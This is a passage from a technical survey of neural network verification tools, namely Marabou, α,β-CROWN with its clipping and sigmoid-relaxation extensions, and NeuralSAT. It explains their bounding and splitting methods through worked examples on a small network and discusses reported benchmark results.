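M has to be large enough. If a neuron can reach 50 and M is 10, the encoding excludes real behaviour of the network, and the solver could "prove" a false property. But a huge M makes the solver slow.

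This is because an integer solver first solves an ordinary linear program in which b can take any value from 0 to 1. It splits on b only if the resulting bound is too loose. With fractional b, the largest value that the four lines allow for h is (s + M)/2. On the small network with M = 1,000, each neuron can output 500.5 at x = (1, 0), and the solver's first bound on y is 1,001. The bound stays loose until the solver has fixed b for both neurons. With hundreds of neurons, the solver again has to try combinations of b values.

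Now replace M with each neuron's own bounds:

h ≤ u·b, h ≤ s − l·(1 − b).

The best fractional choice is b = (s − l)/(u − l), which gives h ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle. So with tight bounds, the integer solver starts from the same relaxation as Planet, and its first bound on y is 3. Tight bounds also show which neurons are stable, and those neurons need no b.

This probably explains part of Gurobi's poor result on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues used one very large M for every neuron, and in their logs Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split and was fast otherwise. Ehlers's experiment used different, smaller networks, but on those a better relaxation alone took Gurobi from impractical to the fastest solver. However, computing the bounds by linear programming requires solving two linear programs per neuron, or 600 per round for an ACAS Xu network.

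### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), it has since changed so much that Reluplex is no longer its default method. Marabou reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and users can also write constraints directly in Python.

The original Marabou supported only ReLU and the maximum. Version 2.0 supports over ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, which fall into three groups:

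| Constraint | What Marabou does when bounds alone do not settle the query |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, clipping, rounding, either-or conditions | splits into linear cases |
| Sigmoid, tanh | adds lines where a proposed solution is wrong |
| Softmax, products of two variables | has no exact method |

Convolutional layers need no entry of their own because, as Ehlers points out, they are just weighted sums that share weights.

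Completeness holds only for the first group. For the sigmoid and tanh, Marabou adds lines as MathSAT does. Each new solution may be only slightly less wrong than the previous one, so the loop is not guaranteed to end. Unlike MathSAT, Marabou treats the sigmoid as a single function and first propagates bounds through the layers, so it should avoid some of MathSAT's failures on the motor networks. For softmax and products, it has only the bounds and a relaxation, so it can prove a property only if these are tight enough.

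DeepSoI replaced Reluplex. Reluplex repairs one neuron at a time, and a repair can break another neuron. DeepSoI instead adds up how far all the neurons are from their correct values and tries to reduce the total while staying inside the relaxation. At the false solution x = (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5, each neuron is 0.5 too high, so the total is 1. A total of 0 means the solution is real. The search is partly random, and if it does not reach 0, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates to have the greatest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex and that it provably converges to a solution if there is one.

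Marabou tightens its bounds every time the search reaches a new case. It offers seven methods for this, from plain intervals to integer programming. Wu and colleagues credit two of them to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. The default method computes linear bounds layer by layer without a linear programming solver, and α,β-CROWN is based on the same approach. Users who have Gurobi can let Marabou compute the bounds and then pass the whole query to Gurobi as an integer program. The two solvers tend to be good at different queries, so this is worth trying.

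Another change made splitting faster. Adding an equation during a search forces the simplex method to recompute its equations, so Marabou introduces a variable such as a = h − s for each neuron in advance. It can then make the neuron active just by setting the upper bound of a to 0. This more than halved the running time of the simplex part.

Marabou can use several processors in two ways. In the first, it divides the query into parts and assigns them to idle processors, dividing a part again if it proves difficult. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and splits on neurons otherwise. In the second, every processor works on the full query with a different random seed, and Marabou uses the answer from the first to finish.

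Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and a time limit of one hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. On one satisfiable query from a robot navigation system, however, the new version took 10.5 seconds and the old one 0.1. This can easily happen on satisfiable queries, because a solver needs only one solution and may find it early by chance. The new version solved five unsatisfiable queries from the same system in 6 to 14 minutes each, while the old version ran out of time on all five.

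These queries test whether the robot can get stuck in a loop. The formula unrolls the robot's behaviour over time, as iSAT3's did for the inverted pendulum, and requires the last state to equal the first, but here every constraint is linear or piecewise linear. Marabou found loops that other search methods had missed, and researchers have since observed such loops in a real robot.

This flexibility is one of Marabou's main strengths. Another group of researchers used Marabou to check whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on computing clusters, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Decima is a graph neural network, which is hard to write as an ONNX file, so they entered it as constraints in Python. Marabou proved that cheating fails on most of the job profiles they examined, and found some on which it works.

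### Choosing where to split

How fast all of these solvers run depends on the order in which they split. A good first split may settle dozens of other neurons, while a bad one leaves two problems that are each as hard as the original. Most solvers choose splits with a quick estimate, because a careful choice takes time.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a slower but better choice of split is worth the extra time. The method picks a few promising neurons, tries a split on each and a further split inside each case, and measures how much progress this makes before choosing the real split. Since the first splits affect everything below them, the method does this only near the start of the search and then returns to the quick estimate.

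In Marabou, progress means the number of neurons that stop being unstable. If a split settles a neurons in one case and b in the other, its score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles 9 neurons in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that settles 5 in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the solver has to finish both cases. The trial splits can also show that another neuron is active in both cases. That neuron is then always active, so the solver never has to split on it.

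Davis and colleagues ran Marabou with two quick estimates: BaBSR, which many verifiers use, and Marabou's own. Each query had a limit of 30 minutes:

| Queries solved | Total | BaBSR | with lookahead | Marabou's own | with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (NAP) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
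| Digits, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Their headline figure of up to 57% more solved queries comes from the first row, where BaBSR went from 30 to 47. Over all 2,355 queries, the gain was 3% with BaBSR and 2% with Marabou's own estimate. With a lookahead depth of 5, they solved 47 of the first-row queries, but with depths of 4 and 6 they solved only 36. That is still more than 30, but such a jump between neighbouring settings suggests that luck played a part in the 57% gain.

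Lookahead is most useful on hard queries. On one easy query it raised the time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while on one hard query it cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN the effect was smaller but steadier. The solver completed 619 of 1,072 image queries with lookahead and 617 without it. On the proofs that required splitting, lookahead reduced the average time by 7% to 22%, depending on the network. α,β-CROWN's usual rule already tries out one split before choosing, which probably left less to gain. α,β-CROWN also could not use the information about settled neurons, because its bounds can loosen when the ranges they start from tighten.

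### Marabou's current status

Marabou is open source, and its permissive licence allows commercial use, unlike iSAT3's. It runs on Linux and macOS, and users can install it with Python's package manager. It can also produce proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers for some kinds of constraint, but not when solving in parallel.

In 2024, just after Marabou came second to α,β-CROWN in the yearly verification competition, Wu and colleagues called it a maturing tool. They were adding full clause learning and planned to support graphics processors, which α,β-CROWN already used and which help most on large networks. Three Marabou developers took part in the lookahead study, which built on the latest version. The study still describes Marabou as running on ordinary processors, so graphics support had apparently not arrived by mid-2026. Others still build on the original algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex*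 (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

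## α,β-CROWN

Planet repeatedly calls a linear programming solver during its search. α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose current team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, replaces nearly all of those calls with matrix multiplications. The resulting bounds can be a little looser, but a graphics processor can compute them for thousands of subproblems at once. The CROWN method produces the bounds, and the tool adjusts two sets of numbers, α and β, to tighten them.

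### Carrying the output back to the inputs

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. To find an upper bound on the output, it works as follows:

1. Find a lower and an upper bound for every neuron's weighted sum.
2. For every neuron, choose two straight lines, one that stays above the activation function over that range and one that stays below it.
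3. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
4. The output is now bounded by a weighted sum of the layer before. Repeat step 3 until only the inputs are left.
5. Set each input to the end of its interval that makes the expression largest.

In the small ReLU network, y = h1 + h2. Both weights are positive, so CROWN bounds each neuron from above with the top edge of Planet's triangle, h ≤ s/2 + 1. Substituting this line for both neurons gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as Planet's linear program. In deeper networks, the linear program can give a tighter bound because it uses both lower edges of each triangle at once, while CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron.

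The same procedure computes the ranges in step 1 by treating each neuron in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²·n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

A bound of 3 settles neither of the two queries, whether y can exceed 2.5 and whether it can exceed 2. The solver therefore splits on a neuron and substitutes again:

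| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |

As with Planet's triangles, three cases with a bound of 2 each are enough to settle both queries.

### α: choosing the lower lines

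For an unstable ReLU, the line a·s is a valid lower bound on h for any slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if the upper end of the neuron's range is at least as far from zero as the lower end, and slope 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the output. Suppose the query is whether y can be negative. Both ranges run from −2 to 2, so CROWN picks slope 1 for both neurons and gets

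y ≥ s1 + s2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2.

Slope 0 would have given the exact bound y ≥ 0, but it isn't always the better choice. For example, slope 1 immediately proves that y is never below 2·x1, while slope 0 fails to prove it.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore tunes the slopes for each query by gradient ascent. These slopes are the α in the tool's name. In the example, the lower bound on y is −2 times the larger of the two slopes, so each step moves the slopes towards 0 and the bound towards its exact value. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the solver can stop after any number of steps. The paper reports speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

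### β: remembering the splits

Suppose the solver had kept slope 1 and split instead. When both neurons are active, y is exactly 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2 on the box. The solver therefore still cannot rule out a negative y, and it has no neuron left to split.

It is stuck because the substitution has dropped the conditions s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0, which must hold for both neurons to be active. Summing the two inequalities gives 2·x1 ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative. A linear programming solver would receive the conditions as constraints, but step 5 of CROWN uses only the box.

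Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the conditions into the bound. For any β1 and β2 that are not negative,

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·s1 − β2·s2,

because the right side only subtracts amounts that are zero or positive in this case. With β1 = β2 = 1 the right side is 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0, which is the exact bound. (Mathematicians call such numbers Lagrange multipliers.) The solver tunes β by gradient ascent along with α, and again every permitted value gives a sound bound.

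Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound is up to a thousand times as fast with this method as with linear programming. When they also tune the bounds of the inner layers, the method generally gives tighter results than typical linear programming verifiers.

For ReLU networks, the multipliers also make the search complete, apart from rounding error. Once the solver has split on every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each subproblem, and the optimal β gives the exact bound.

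### Why graphics processors help

A graphics processor is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Backward substitution can be done this way because it consists of matrix multiplications, and every subproblem uses the same weight matrices, with only the lines and the multipliers differing. The simplex method is poorly suited to a graphics processor because each step depends on the result of the last, and different subproblems need different steps.

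α,β-CROWN processes subproblems much faster than Reluplex. Reluplex's proofs of the first ACAS Xu property took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours, excluding timeouts, or about four splits per second. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) lists about 7.2 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu benchmark in less than five minutes, or roughly 25,000 per second. Part of the gap comes from newer hardware, and on ACAS Xu α,β-CROWN splits the five inputs rather than the neurons. Even so, α,β-CROWN can process many more subproblems in the same time than a solver that does careful reasoning on each one.

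### Cutting planes

Even with the best slopes, the lines describe one neuron at a time. They therefore allow combinations of neuron values that no input produces, such as h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x = (1, 0). A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes some of these combinations but no real ones. For the small network,

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

holds for every input in the box. (It holds with equality at the four corners, and between them y curves only upward, so it stays below the plane.) This inequality lowers the bound from x1 + 2 to x1 + 1, which is at most 2, so the solver could prove both queries without a split. No line for a single neuron can do this.

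Integer programming solvers routinely produce cutting planes. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first method in this family that can use them. It adds these inequalities to the bound as β-CROWN adds split conditions. The results stay sound as long as the inequalities are valid.

BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from the verifier's own search instead. Suppose the solver has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. With b = 1 for an active neuron and b = 0 for an inactive one, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

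b3 + (1 − b7) ≤ 1.

This is the same idea as a learned clause in iSAT, written as a linear inequality so it can tighten bounds elsewhere in the search. It also scales to networks where earlier cutting-plane methods fail.

How much the cuts help depends on the network. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, β-CROWN verified 71% of the images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76%, against an upper bound of 76.5%. On a larger network for colour photographs, the figures were 47%, 49.5% and 51%, with an upper bound of 65%, so even BICCOS left about one image in seven undecided.

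### Clip-and-Verify

The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its weighted sum, and a wide range makes them loose. Every split narrows these ranges a little, but recomputing them is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Earlier versions of α,β-CROWN therefore computed the ranges once, at the start, and then tightened only the bound on the output.

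Clip-and-Verify narrows the neurons' ranges with inequalities that the solver already has. For the query "can y exceed 2.5?", the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 restricts counterexamples to x1 above 0.5, so the solver cuts off the rest of the box. It then applies the stored formulas for each neuron to the smaller box. Planet does the same kind of narrowing with linear programming, whereas Clip-and-Verify does a short calculation for each input. The update takes about 0.3 seconds on the network above.

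This method, called relaxed clipping, always produces a box, so an inequality that only cuts off a corner doesn't shrink it. For example, if neuron 1 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which excludes half of the square. But x1 and x2 can each still take every value from −1 to 1, so the box stays the same.

Complete clipping applies the inequality to each neuron directly. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer has the upper bound 2·x1 + x2. On the box this can reach 3. With a multiplier β for the inequality, the bound becomes

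2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (2 − β)·x1 + (1 − β)·x2,

whose maximum on the box is |2 − β| + |1 − β|. This is smallest for β between 1 and 2, where it equals 1. So the neuron's upper bound drops from 3 to 1. The solver doesn't need gradient steps to find this β, because the best value is always 0 or one at which some coefficient becomes zero. It sorts these values and picks the right one. If there are several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this with Gurobi, limited to ten iterations per problem. Their routine took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi 2.47, with similar accuracy.

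They measured the effect on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the inputs. These are controllers with Lyapunov functions (lsnc), ACAS Xu, and networks from computer systems (NN4Sys):

| | lsnc | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subproblems without clipping | 142.3 million | 7.2 million | 4.4 million |
| with relaxed clipping, in its better variant | 66.4 million | 2.6 million | 2.3 million |
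| with complete clipping | 5.3 million | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |
| Time without clipping | 115 s | 281 s | 1,581 s |
| with relaxed clipping, in its better variant | 98 s | 150 s | 1,166 s |
| with complete clipping | 84 s | 169 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took much longer. On NN4Sys, it removed about half of the subproblems but made the tool 80% slower. Relaxed clipping saved time on lsnc, NN4Sys and ACAS Xu. The time comparisons are less certain than the subproblem counts, since the baseline appears to come from the 2024 competition and may have run on different hardware. Across the three benchmarks, clipping produced only one additional proof, on ACAS Xu.

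The gain from clipping is clearer on problems the tool could not solve before. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a controller for a simulated quadrotor is stable over a large set of states. Without clipping, the tool had no answer after three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and about 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger set of states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and more than a billion subproblems.

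Clipping also helps when the solver splits on neurons. On one benchmark of image networks, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS. On a second, it raised the number from 135 to 140 with β-CROWN and from 138 to 144 with BICCOS.

### Straight lines for the sigmoid

Nothing in the backward substitution requires a ReLU. It needs only a line above and a line below each activation function. Zhang and colleagues find these for the sigmoid from its shape, which curves upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones:

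| Range of the weighted sum | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | any tangent | the secant through both end points |
| Only negative | the secant through both end points | any tangent |
| Both signs | through the left end point, touching the curve at a positive value | through the right end point, touching the curve at a negative value |

If a range includes both negative and positive values but is so lopsided that the tangent line would touch the curve outside the range, the secant replaces the tangent line. A binary search finds the point where the tangent line touches the curve. The same rules work for tanh and arctan. Zhang and colleagues found that curved activation functions added only about 20% to the running time.

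The small sigmoid network has weighted sums between −2 and 2. The upper line starts at the left end point (−2, 0.119) and touches the curve at about 0.917:

h ≤ 0.5273 + 0.2041·s.

Adding this up for the two neurons gives

y ≤ 1.0546 + 0.4081·x1 ≤ 1.463.

One pass therefore proves that y never exceeds 1.47, for which iSAT needed ten rounds of propagation.

α has a counterpart here too. The upper line may touch the curve anywhere from 0.917 to 2, and gradient steps can move the point. At s = 1, where both neurons are when y is largest, the line gives the exact maximum.

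For a single neuron, iSAT's sigmoid propagator is more exact than these lines. When the weighted sum is between −2 and 2, the propagator returns the neuron's true range, 0.119 to 0.881, while the upper line reaches 0.935. But the lines give a much better bound on the sum of two such neurons. Adding the two intervals gives an upper bound of 1.76 because of the dependency problem, while the lines still contain x1 and x2 when the solver adds them, so the x2 terms cancel.

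Splitting increases this advantage. Over a stretch of width 0.5, the sigmoid can rise by up to 0.125, and an interval has to cover the whole rise. A secant over the same stretch stays within about 0.003 of the curve. Halving the width halves the maximum rise but divides the secant's maximum error by four.

Intervals can be the better choice when the range is wide. If the weighted sum lies between −10 and 10, the sigmoid's upper bounding line reaches about 1.48, although the sigmoid itself never exceeds 1.

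### The tightest possible lines

In *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) mention several earlier ways to choose the lines that bound a sigmoid. Some minimise the area between the lines or keep them parallel, and one comes with a proof that its fixed lines are the tightest. They argue that the lines should instead adapt to the query, as α lets them do for ReLU.

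For this they derive a formula that gives the intercept of a tangent from its slope k. The tangent touches the sigmoid at

s = ±arccosh(1/(2k) − 1),

with plus for upper lines and minus for lower ones, and the intercept is sigmoid(s) − k·s. For k = 0.1966 this gives s = 1 and an intercept of 0.5345, the line that proved the small network's bound in the discussion of MathSAT. The solver now has one number per neuron to tune. It computes the smallest and largest permitted slope in advance and keeps the slope between them.

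Chevalier and colleagues compared their method, α-sig, with α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were always tighter, but by at most about 1%. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bounds ranged from 28% better to 33% worse. α-sig was 8 to 360 times as fast, partly because the two programs are written in different languages.

α-sig had worse results because it started from plain interval bounds on the weighted sums, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Even the best line is loose over a range that is too wide, so narrowing the ranges can improve a verifier's results more than perfecting the lines.

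### GenBaB: splitting curved functions

One way to tighten the linear bounds on a neuron is to split its input range. A ReLU is split at zero because it is linear on each side, but no split makes a sigmoid linear. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which can split the input range of any nonlinear function at any point. Each part gets its own linear bounds, and multipliers enforce the split as in β-CROWN.

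The best place to split a range is not always the middle. For a sigmoid between −2 and 2, the area between the two lines is about 0.22. A split at 0 reduces the total to 0.16, and a split at 1.2 reduces it to 0.15. Before verification, GenBaB computes the best points for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. It does this once per network, which takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

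The solver also has to choose which neuron to split. To compare the options with little computation, it carries the new lines back only as far as the neuron in question, then uses a formula stored during the first pass to get from there to the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that this estimate matters far more than the splitting point. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, a simpler rule verified 34 images and the new estimate verified 57. Optimising the splitting points added one more. The splitting points helped more on networks with GELU, an activation function common in transformers, raising the count from 74 to 82 on a network of the same size.

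Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB with a limit of 300 seconds per query. "Possible" means that an attack program had found no counterexample:

| Network | Possible | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sigmoid, 6 × 100 neurons | 93 | 62 | 71 |
| Digits, sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 92 | 62 | 62 |
| Digits, sigmoid, convolutional | 97 | 84 | 92 |
| Digits, tanh, 6 × 100 | 94 | 65 | 65 |
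| Digits, tanh, 6 × 200 | 97 | 72 | 78 |
| Photographs, sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Photographs, sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| Photographs, tanh, 4 × 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Photographs, tanh, 6 × 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Photographs, vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Photographs, vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

The photograph rows exclude every image that plain CROWN could verify, so they cover only the harder queries. Each pixel in these queries can change by at most 1/255 of the full range. Splitting roughly doubled the number of proofs on the small networks but added few on the larger ones. It added none on two of the digit networks. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds there were too loose for splitting to help, perhaps because these networks were not trained to be robust.

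The large gains in the transformer rows come mostly from splitting ReLUs rather than curved functions. These transformers contain ReLU neurons as well as products, quotients and exponentials. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, they verified 47 images on the first model and 55 on the second, compared with 49 and 56 when they also split the curved functions. The transformers are also tiny by current standards. Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on a vision transformer from the same line of work and put its size at about 76,000 parameters.

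A more practical test used a network that plans the output of power plants. The queries include the physical constraints on the grid, which contain sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 queries, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the tool proved 16.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that GenBaB is complete. The search ends when no subproblem is left or when time runs out. However often the solver splits a sigmoid, each part is still curved, so the bounding lines never match it exactly, whereas they do match a split ReLU. If the true maximum is below the threshold, enough splits should in principle prove the property. If the two are equal, the proof succeeds only if a line happens to touch the curve at exactly the right point. iSAT and dReal have the same weakness, but they return a candidate or "δ-satisfiable" where α,β-CROWN reports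 a timeout.

### The tool today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists α,β-CROWN in first place. The tool entered every benchmark, including some available only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, so it presumably reads that format. It accepts convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers, and general formulas built from supported operations. For smaller networks, it can also pass the query to an integer programming solver, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN.

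Other developers have begun to build on α,β-CROWN. The references for Bright, a competing verifier from the University of Kent, include the α-CROWN and β-CROWN papers. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, includes an interface to α,β-CROWN in its R2026a release.

The code is public and runs on CPUs or GPUs, with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Some benchmarks require a Gurobi licence.

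## NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, which Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen develop at George Mason University, uses a SAT-style search that learns clauses from failed branches. The basic search in α,β-CROWN moves on to the next branch without analyzing why the last one failed. Planet combined a SAT solver with linear programming in 2017. NeuralSAT instead does most of the arithmetic with bound propagation, and it has proved properties of networks with tens of thousands of neurons.

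*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduces NeuralSAT. DPLL(T) is the standard design of SMT solvers. DPLL searches over true and false values, and T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic, which a second program handles.

### One Boolean variable per neuron

NeuralSAT first looks for a counterexample by random sampling and by following gradients. If that fails, it creates a Boolean variable for every ReLU neuron, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. It then repeats four steps:

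1. Apply the clauses. If a clause says "neuron 4 or neuron 7 is active" and neuron 4 is inactive, then neuron 7 must be active.
2. Check the arithmetic. A linear programming solver tests whether any allowed input fits the states assigned so far, and narrows the input ranges. Bound propagation then computes new ranges for the other neurons and the output.
3. If step 1 or 2 shows that no counterexample is left, learn a clause from this conflict and undo one or more guesses.
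4. Otherwise, assign every neuron that the new ranges show to be stable. Then pick one of the remaining neurons and guess its state.

If every neuron has a state and there is no conflict, the network is linear on the remaining inputs and the linear programming solver has found a counterexample. If a conflict occurs when no guess is left to undo, the query is unsatisfiable.

SMT developers usually advise against deriving every implied assignment at every step, because it takes too long. Duong and colleagues found that doing so adds only about 4% to the running time on average. Bound propagation has to compute the neurons' ranges anyway, so NeuralSAT only needs to check their signs.

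### The small network in three conflicts

For the query "can y exceed 2.5?", a run on the small ReLU network looks like this:

| Known or guessed | Upper bound on y | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | guesses that neuron 1 is inactive |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | finds a conflict and learns "neuron 1 is active" |
| Neuron 1 active | 3 | guesses that neuron 2 is inactive |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | finds a conflict and learns "neuron 2 is active" |
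| Both active | 2 | finds a conflict with no guess left to undo |

In the last row, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the query is unsatisfiable. The same run also proves that y never exceeds 2.

### What the learned clauses save

Clause learning saved no work here, since α,β-CROWN closes the same three cases. Each learned clause only records which half of a split is left to check. *PICID* (2025), a paper on clause learning in neural network verifiers, calls a one-neuron clause of this kind trivial.

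As in iSAT, clauses are more useful when some of the guesses are unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the network had ten more neurons that barely affect y, and the solver split on those first. Plain branch and bound may then have to rule out an inactive neuron 1 for each combination of the ten neurons' states, up to 1,024 times, while a solver that identifies neuron 1 as the only cause of the conflict rules out that case once.

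Finding the cause of a conflict is difficult because bound propagation combines the effects of all the guesses in one calculation. A solver can always build a clause from every guess it has made, but that clause excludes only the branch it has just closed, which plain branch and bound would not revisit either. *PICID* obtains shorter clauses by analysing a proof of each conflict and leaving out any guess whose bounds the proof doesn't use.

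A good rule for choosing splits also reduces the savings, because it avoids splitting on irrelevant neurons. NeuralSAT has such a rule, which estimates how much each split would improve the output bounds.

Duong and colleagues report that the clauses learned on a network with 62,464 neurons contained 16 neurons on average, so each clause can rule out 2^62,448 combinations of states. But any solver that closes a branch after 16 splits rules out just as many. The extra benefit of learning a clause depends on how many of the solver's guesses the clause leaves out.

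Learned clauses can also help with later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that they remain valid for the same network if the new query allows no additional inputs and no additional bad outputs. For example, "neuron 1 is active" follows from y > 2.5, so the solver can start with this clause when it checks whether y can exceed 2.7. It cannot reuse the clause for a threshold of 1.5, because y is 1.6 at x = (0.6, −1), where neuron 1 is inactive. Such reuse is helpful when a user checks robustness to smaller and smaller changes to the same image.

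### Restarts

A bad first split can leave the solver stuck in an unpromising part of the search, so NeuralSAT restarts from time to time. It drops all its guesses, keeps the learned clauses and splits on the neurons in a different order. Even a clause that includes every guess behind a conflict can help after a restart, since the new order may lead to the same combination again.

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard robustness queries about networks that classify colour photographs. They allowed half an hour per query and up to three restarts, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 properties with restarts and 38 without.

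Duong and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of restarts and clause learning. But both versions learned clauses, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the clauses and how much came from trying another order. They expect that restarts without learned clauses would help little, but they did not test this. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 queries in the same study, so the queries can be solved without a SAT-style search.

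The comparison with Marabou is also inconclusive. NeuralSAT did much better on large networks, and Duong and colleagues see this as evidence that clause learning, which Marabou lacked, helps. But Marabou returned errors on every query in one of the large benchmarks, so something other than its search may have caused its worse results.

### Stabilization and parallel search

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, added two techniques that have since become part of NeuralSAT.

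The first, neuron stabilization, looks for neurons with only one possible state given the guesses so far. For example, in the query "can y exceed 1.5?" on the small network, neuron 1 can be active or inactive at the start. If the solver guesses that neuron 2 is inactive, then y = h1, so h1 must be above 1.5. Neuron 1 must therefore be active, and the solver can assign it without another guess.

Bound propagation is often too loose to detect this. NeuralSAT writes the network, the query and the current guesses as an integer program, and uses Gurobi to compute the minimum and maximum of each selected neuron's weighted sum. Because this computation is slow, NeuralSAT tries at most 64 neurons at a time, starting with those whose range has an endpoint closest to zero. If Gurobi doesn't finish, the search continues with the old bounds. The method stabilizes most neurons early in the search, when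 each one removes the most later branches.

The same research group has also used this idea in reverse, to make benchmarks harder. According to Ladner and colleagues, its ReluSplitter program rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. One way to do this is to replace a value z, which a stable neuron would pass on unchanged, by

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

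This always equals z, but if c lies inside the range of z, both new neurons are unstable.

The second technique is parallel search. NeuralSAT keeps both states instead of guessing one and returning to the other later, and it processes up to 4,000 partial assignments at once. It adds the clauses from all of them to a common list before the next round. Jumping back over irrelevant guesses matters less because the solver has already started on the alternatives.

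Duong and colleagues measured the effect on 51 hard queries about networks for handwritten digits, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The average times count every timeout as 15 minutes:

| | Solved, out of 51 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| with stabilization | 6 | 833 s |
| with parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| with parallel search and stabilization | 38 | 431 s |
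| with all three | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilization added only two solved queries on its own but 24 when combined with parallel search. Duong and colleagues explain that stabilization narrows the search tree, so each parallel round covers more of it. Again, no version ran without clause learning.

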